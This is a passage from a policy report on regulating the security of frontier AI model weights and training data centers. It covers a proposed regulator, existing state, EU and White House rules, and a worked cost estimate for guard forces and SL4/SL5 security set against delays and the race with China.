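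RAND's middle tier is also very wide, since its upper limit is a thousand times its lower one. GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so it would fall under the same rules as GPT-4. The bottom tier has no lower limit, and a real statute would need one. RAND suggests that the baseline standards could match SL3, in which case a university group with a small language model might have to defend it against crime syndicates.

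Compute still works well for deciding which companies a regulator should look at first, and SAFE-AI's board could move the thresholds. The board would also need the power to raise or lower a model's tier after testing what the model can do. Otherwise a dangerous model could escape the strictest rules because its developer trained it efficiently.

### Scarce experts and missing standards

SAFE-AI would turn an office that mostly advises companies into one that could halt a training run. To do that well, the office would need people who understand both AI systems and how foreign intelligence services operate. Frontier developers want to hire the same people and can pay experienced security engineers far more than the federal government, which caps most salaries at just under $200,000. RAND acknowledges that the government may lack the expertise to write the requirements and keep them current.

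Penetration testers are scarce too. Government teams have trouble keeping staff and face heavy demand from the military, and CISA's team shrank in 2025. But the agency would oversee only a handful of Tier 1 developers, whereas HIPAA covers more than a million organizations.

The agency would also lack some of the standards it was supposed to enforce. RAND compared 126 of the measures recommended for SL2 to SL4 with five widely used sets of standards and guidance. It found no detailed standard for several of the measures most specific to model weights, including monitoring how software interacts with the weights, having a team regularly try to steal them, and limiting how much data a model can send out. It also found none for confidential computing, which uses the chip's hardware to shield data while the chip works on it. As of 2025, nobody had used confidential computing at the scale needed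 to train frontier models.

An outcome-based rule could partly fill these gaps, since the agency could require a developer to stop a specified type of attacker without saying how. But the agency's staff would have to judge each plan individually, as CFATS reviewers did, so the lack of standards would make the hiring problem worse. Rushed standards, though, might lock in methods that engineers later find inadequate.

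Regulators could build on existing standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends using NIST's controls for high-impact federal systems as an interim baseline and documenting where the networks that link AI chips need different controls. NIST is also adapting those controls to AI systems, according to Farmer and Abutouq. The foundation also says that, except at sites that handle classified work, data center standards seldom do enough about the signals that equipment gives off. A nearby spy could try to reconstruct data from those signals.

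### Developers that rent their clusters

SAFE-AI would place its duties on the developer, which can control who may copy its model weights wherever they are stored. That avoids the main gap in the British bill. But the owner of a rented cluster would still control its doors, technicians and maintenance records. Although developers would have to tell the agency who supplied their computing power, RAND doesn't explain what the agency could demand from that supplier.

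Contracts can fill part of the gap. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies building data centers, recommends assigning security duties by contract while a site is still being planned. But a contract can't give a government inspector power over a company that the statute doesn't cover. The developer could promise access on the landlord's behalf, but if the landlord refused, the agency could punish only the developer. A statute would work better if it gave landlords a few duties, including admitting inspectors.

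FedRAMP shows how a rule can protect one copy of a model but not another. Federal agencies can use models from OpenAI and Anthropic through approved cloud services. But as Mitch and colleagues point out, the developers don't have to apply the full set of FedRAMP controls to the systems where they build those models.

### What binds developers now

Frontier developers already have some security duties, but no American rule sets a minimum level of protection for model weights across the industry.

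| Rule or commitment | Can anyone enforce it? | Does it cover weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own frameworks | Not by themselves, but California can fine a large developer for breaking its own | Often, at a level the developer chooses |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Yes, for unreleased models, but with no minimum level |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Much as in California |
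| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Yes, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
| White House Accord | No | The published deadlines don't mention them |
| NIST's draft SP 800-239 | No, unless a contract or later rule adopts it | Indirectly, by covering the systems that store and run models |

Several developers have published frameworks in which they promise to strengthen security as their models become more capable. The frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on at least six different sets of standards and guidance, according to a review that Mitch and colleagues cite. This makes it hard for customers and officials to compare them. A developer can also rewrite its own framework when it becomes inconvenient.

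California made such promises partly enforceable. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights against unauthorized copying or changes. But no official has to approve the framework, so a developer can limit what the state can enforce by promising little. The duty to report incidents is even weaker, because a theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. A developer wouldn't have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model if the theft hurt no one.

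New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no immediate danger to life.

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest, requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this group. The European Commission has been able to enforce the requirement since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign it must state which attackers they intend to stop, including outside criminals and insiders, and protect the model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. They must also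 report a serious breach, including stolen weights, within five days. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

The code handles aging models better than SAFE-AI does, because the code's security commitment doesn't apply to models less capable than one that anyone can download. But the Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, so it may not cover one that a developer keeps for internal use, even though that could be the developer's most valuable model.

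The newest US commitments come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed on September 29, 2026. It provides for internal controls, monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary but "morally binding," and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its message as "police yourselves."

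In December the companies agreed that by December 31 each would form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Each is also to set minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline, and each company will write the standards that its auditor checks. An auditor could usefully examine how a company protects its weights, but only if the company includes that in the audit.

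NIST's draft is more relevant to training clusters. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, July 2026) compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. The draft divides a site's computing systems into zones for access, management, computing and storage. It leaves the site perimeter, buildings, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to a related project.

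Within the computing systems, the draft covers several ways to steal or corrupt a model, including distillation, malicious insiders and tampering with the low-level software that starts a server. It also warns that attackers could intercept traffic between data centers that train a model together. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) reports that the draft treats security as a responsibility shared by the site's operator, its tenants and the model's owner, but focuses mainly on the operator. Among other measures, the draft recommends limiting each user's access, using confidential computing and requiring human approval for critical steps.

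Private companies can ignore NIST's draft, which is an analysis with basic recommendations and not yet a full standard. But the government often writes NIST guidance into contracts, as it did with the 110 measures for defense contractors, and Wiley expects this could happen again. NIST took comments until September 25. A finished version could supply some of the standards SAFE-AI would need, although Congress would still have to create an agency to enforce them.

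Members of Congress have proposed broader laws on frontier AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June 2026 discussion draft, has provisions on CAISI, transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers, and SAFE-AI has counterparts to all of them. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would create a civilian-led federal framework for overseeing frontier AI (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor, argues that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned." SAFE-AI's regulator would also be civilian, but it would depend on the National Security Agency for some of its hardest tests and could hardly publish the results until the weaknesses they revealed were fixed.

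## What such rules would require and cost at one training cluster

No regulator has published an estimate of what security rules would cost at a frontier AI site, but a worked example can show the rough scale. The example here is a training campus with one gigawatt of server power, owned and used by a frontier developer. Some of the inputs come from published figures, and the rest are assumptions that affect the result.

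### What the campus costs per day

A typical site costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Computing equipment accounts for $30 billion of that, and buildings, cooling, power equipment and land for the other $14 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports other estimates of around $35 billion per gigawatt from the broker Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia.

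If the chips stay useful for five years and everything else for 15, dividing each cost by its useful life gives about $6.9 billion a year, or $580 million a month and $19 million a day. This leaves out the return investors expect. Epoch AI includes that return by counting 24 percent of server costs and 13 percent of building costs each year, which would raise the annual total to $9 billion.

Assume also that 1,000 people have physical or remote access to the campus, counting technicians, contractors and the developer's own engineers.

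### Guards and a compliance program

Nuclear plants give a starting point for estimating the cost of a guard force. American Action Forum, a think tank, cites an older estimate of 9,000 security staff at 61 plants, or nearly 150 per plant. If each guard costs $150,000 a year, including benefits, training and equipment, a force of 150 would cost $22.5 million a year.

Industry figures give a ceiling for the yearly cost of physical security at a nuclear plant. Physical security makes up about 10 percent of a plant's operating and maintenance costs, according to the Idaho National Laboratory (INL). NEI's *Nuclear Costs in Context* (2025) puts the total cost of generation, which also includes fuel and capital spending, at $31.76 per megawatt-hour. Ten percent of that total would be $28 million for a one-gigawatt reactor running all year, so the example uses $30 million.

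The added cost of a rule would be lower, because any campus this valuable already has fences and guards. The NRC estimated that its final security rule for power reactors, which already had guard forces, would cost all the sites together about $116 million up front and $39 million a year. The estimated annual cost was less than $1 million per site.

No good public figure exists for the cost of a complete grid-style compliance program. If it required 50 specialists at $300,000 each, $5 million for software and testing, and $5,000 a year to vet each of the 1,000 people, the total would be $25 million a year. That is well above what the Pentagon expected a larger contractor to spend annually on the department's extra measures against state hackers.

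### SL4 and SL5

The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues describes what SL5 would require at such a campus. The network would have no connection to the outside world. Systems that can read the model weights would sit in a separate enclave inside it and run only code that the developer had tested and cryptographically signed, so engineers could not write and run code there interactively. Rooms would be shielded against radio signals, with double-door entrances and, where safety codes allow, no windows. Nobody could be inside alone. Staff would carry large transfers out of the enclave on encrypted drives, which the draft acknowledges might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

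The only published cost for SL5 is in Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which says full-scale facilities would require "tens of billions in funding." An ordinary one-gigawatt campus already costs $44 billion, so that figure is little help in working out how much the security would add. No comparable estimate exists for SL4.

The figures in this part of the example are guesses. SL4 would raise the yearly capital cost by 3 percent and require 200 more security staff at $300,000 each, while SL5 would raise it by 15 percent and require 500. These costs would be in addition to those of the guards and the compliance program.

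| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of yearly capital cost | Idle time that costs the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor-style guard force | $30 million | 0.4% | 1.6 days |
| Grid-style compliance program | $25 million | 0.4% | 1.3 days |
| Extra measures for SL4 | $270 million | 4% | 2 weeks |
| Extra measures for SL5 | $1.2 billion | 17% | 9 weeks |

The table leaves out the cost of slower research, which could be larger than any cost it lists. If SL5 procedures made the campus 10 percent less productive, the loss would be another $690 million a year. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, said that dividing information as strictly as secret government programs do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that protecting research ideas as well as weights could lead to limits on remote work, travel and communication.

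Reaching SL5 would also take years, however much a developer spent. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3. The task force wants them to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to, but only after years of preparation, because chipmakers need that long to design in the necessary hardware protections. Epoch AI found that large sites take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach one gigawatt, so a developer could finish a campus before suitable chips existed. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Epoch AI assumes in its cost model, fall short of the draft standard, partly because they rely on the host computer's processor for some protections. A developer that had to replace all its computing equipment after two years would write off $18 billion. That is an extreme case, but it supports the argument in IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*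 that building security in from the start is cheaper than adding it later.

Running a finished model is easier to secure than training one. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could build an SL5 site for running models today with proven technology. The site would have fixed software and limited connections, which might suit a military customer but not researchers who change their code every day. A rule could therefore require SL5 for some copies of the weights years before it could reasonably require it for a training cluster.

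### What a month of delay costs

A finished campus that waits a month for permission to start loses a month of its useful life, worth $580 million. That is more than ten times the yearly cost of the guards and the compliance program combined. A 1 percent loss of output would cost $69 million a year, which is also more than the two combined. This holds under a wide range of assumptions.

| Assumption | Yearly capital cost | One idle month | Idle days that cost as much as a year of guards and compliance |
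|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $6.9 billion | $580 million | 2.9 |
| Chips last three years | $10.9 billion | $910 million | 1.8 |
| Chips last seven years | $5.2 billion | $430 million | 3.8 |
| Campus costs $35 billion | $5.5 billion | $460 million | 3.6 |
| Campus costs $60 billion | $9.5 billion | $790 million | 2.1 |
| Investors' return included | $9.0 billion | $750 million | 2.2 |

If guards and compliance cost ten times as much as assumed, they would still cost only about as much as a month of delay in the base case. But the assumed cost of SL5 equals the cost of nine weeks of idle time every year.

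Depreciation probably understates what a delay costs the developer. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A campus that would have matched the record if it had opened on time would be about 10 percent below it after a one-month delay and half the record size after a seven-month delay.

These figures apply only to a finished campus that sits idle. A developer that waits before buying the chips loses time but not $19 million a day. A regulator could also avoid most of the cost by reviewing the security plan during construction and committing to a deadline. Without these steps, reviews can take years. GAO once expected the chemical program's backlog to take seven years or more to clear. A one-year wait for a finished campus would cost $6.9 billion, more than five times the assumed yearly cost of SL5.

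The same arithmetic makes IFP's offer of faster grid connections look attractive. If a developer's chips would otherwise sit idle, connecting one month earlier could save enough to pay for ten years of guards and compliance.

### Fines or the power to halt operations

The maximum grid penalty is a little over $1.5 million per violation per day, about 8 percent of the campus's daily capital cost. Penalties would match the cost of leaving the campus idle only if it had 12 or 13 simultaneous violations, each penalized at the maximum.

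Whether a fine that size deters depends on what the developer gains by breaking the rule. Skipping the guard force would save about $82,000 a day, so a fine of up to $1.5 million a day would be a strong deterrent if inspectors noticed and the regulator charged close to that. The fine would do little to deter a violation if compliance meant stopping the cluster. A developer that found a serious weakness during a training run could keep training for a week, pay about $10.5 million in fines, and still save more than $120 million by not pausing.

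Developers face this temptation even without a regulator. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about how to contain a breach and recover from it. A developer that suspects an intrusion but isn't sure may hesitate to investigate if doing so costs $19 million a day.

The power to halt operations would therefore matter more than fines for the most serious violations. A one-week halt would cost the owner about $133 million, before counting the lost research. A regulator might be reluctant to impose so large a penalty, particularly if officials feared falling behind China. Halting training also doesn't protect weights that remain on a connected system. An order to cut outside connections or take the weights offline would address theft more directly, and a regulator could issue it more readily if the order let some work continue.

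### When a measure is worth its cost

A security measure pays for society when the reduction it brings in the probability of theft, multiplied by the loss from a theft, exceeds the measure's cost:

(fall in yearly probability of theft) × (loss from a theft) > (yearly cost of the measure)

If a theft would cost society $10 billion, the extra measures for SL4 break even when they reduce the yearly chance of theft by 2.7 percentage points, for example from 5 percent to 2.3 percent.

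| Measure | Yearly cost | Break-even fall if the loss is $1 billion | If $10 billion | If $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards and compliance program | $55 million | 5.5 points | 0.55 points | 0.055 points |
| Extra measures for SL4 | $270 million | 27 points | 2.7 points | 0.27 points |
| Extra measures for SL5 | $1.2 billion | Impossible | 12 points | 1.2 points |
| SL5 with 10% less output | $1.9 billion | Impossible | 19 points | 1.9 points |

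A cheap measure can still fail this test. Armed guards, for example, might barely lower the probability of theft, although they would reduce the risk of sabotage.

The developer would lose less from a theft than society would, because it would still have its model and most of its customers. Suppose it would lose $1 billion and society as a whole would lose $10 billion. The developer would then pay for SL4 only if the measures cut the yearly risk by at least 27 percentage points, ten times the reduction that would justify them for society. Nevo gives the example of a foreign government that plants a hidden backdoor for use in a war. The backdoor doesn't reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little financial reason to look for it. A developer may also judge the public risk differently than the government would. IAPS reports that OpenAI did not notify the authorities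 of a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the attacker was acting alone.

Competition also makes delay more expensive for a single developer than for society. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to a domestic rival, but those customers still get a product. Nevo argues that this discourages developers from spending heavily on security unless their rivals do too. A common rule would remove much of this disadvantage, although idle chips would still be a waste.

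The size of the loss is the least reliable number in the calculation. It is better measured by what the thief gains and what others suffer than by what the developer spent on the model, since the developer still has the model. Both the gain and the harm depend on how far ahead the model is. In June 2026 a freely available Chinese model, GLM-5.2, matched models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks with little supervision, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). A thief gains little by stealing a model's weights once a comparable model is free to download. An unreleased model that could do AI research might be worth far more, because the thief could use it to build the next one.

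Rare disasters make the estimate even harder. A 1 percent chance that a stolen model would lead to $1 trillion in damage would add $10 billion to the expected loss, while a 0.1 percent chance would add $1 billion. Nobody has data that could distinguish between those probabilities, yet the choice between them could decide whether SL4 passes the test. A regulator can estimate costs much more reliably than benefits, so it makes sense to begin with measures whose benefits would exceed their costs even if the loss were modest.

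### The race with China

The objection that strict rules would help Chinese competitors is stronger against rules that add delay than against rules that add cost.

Added cost would have a fairly small effect on the US lead over China. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about ten times China's computing power and equates that to a lead of one to two years. It estimates that safety laws focused on disclosure and testing would add 1 to 2 percent to training costs, reducing the advantage to about 9.8 times. The security measures in this example cost more. If a developer with a fixed budget had to spend 17 percent more for the same computing power, the advantage would fall to about 8.5 times, which on the post's scale would shorten the lead by three to seven weeks. SL4 would shorten it by one to two weeks.

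Outright delay is more serious, especially if the lead over Chinese models is shorter than the post suggests. IFP estimates that Chinese models are only a few months behind on average. A rule that kept finished campuses idle for six months could erase that lead, so the objection applies strongly to a slow licensing process.

Supporters of strict rules reply that a successful theft would remove the lead that the rules are said to endanger. Suppose the lead is six months and stolen weights would eliminate it. A rule that delays each model by two weeks saves more of the lead than it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance that the model is stolen by more than about 8 percentage points. A three-month delay would need a reduction of more than 50 points, which few rules could achieve. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, accepts that it is reasonable to think protection would slow research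 too much, but argues that protection is sometimes worth the effort, particularly for model weights.

The reply is somewhat too simple, because a Chinese developer with stolen weights would still have less computing power for running the model and training its successor. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, argues that stolen models could still help China reach lasting parity by speeding up its AI research. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows developers' safety practices, adds that a developer whose models are easily stolen can't give safety much priority without being overtaken. Security could therefore give American developers more time to be careful.

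Even if China caught up completely, sabotage would still be a reason to protect training clusters. Thiergart argues that the incentive to sabotage a rival would rise steeply if two countries were evenly matched just as AI began to automate its own development, because a country that lost a few weeks might be unable to make them up.

### Smaller developers

Fixed security costs are proportionally much larger at a small site. At the same rate per megawatt, a 20-megawatt cluster would have a yearly capital cost of about $139 million. A guard force and a compliance program at the full $55 million would add 40 percent to that, compared with 0.8 percent at the one-gigawatt campus. The largest developers could absorb the cost of a strict rule and might welcome one that kept new competitors out. Mitch and colleagues also warn of barriers for small companies and recommend matching requirements to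 each company's risk and ability to comply.

Such a rule would not apply to most small developers if it covered only models dangerous enough to be worth stealing. The difficult case is a small company with a very capable model. Exempting it because of its size would give thieves an easy target, but the full cost of compliance could put it out of business.

Sharing secure buildings would reduce this problem. If ten developers each rented 20 megawatts at one site and split the expense of guards, each would pay $3 million a year for them instead of $30 million. The landlord could also run part of the compliance program for all of them, though each developer would still have to control who could copy its weights. A single break-in could expose several companies' models, so the site would need strong separation between tenants. Nevo's proposed government-backed pilot facilities, designed to run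 models but not to train them from scratch, could also help in an emergency by housing models that turned out to need strong protection only after training.
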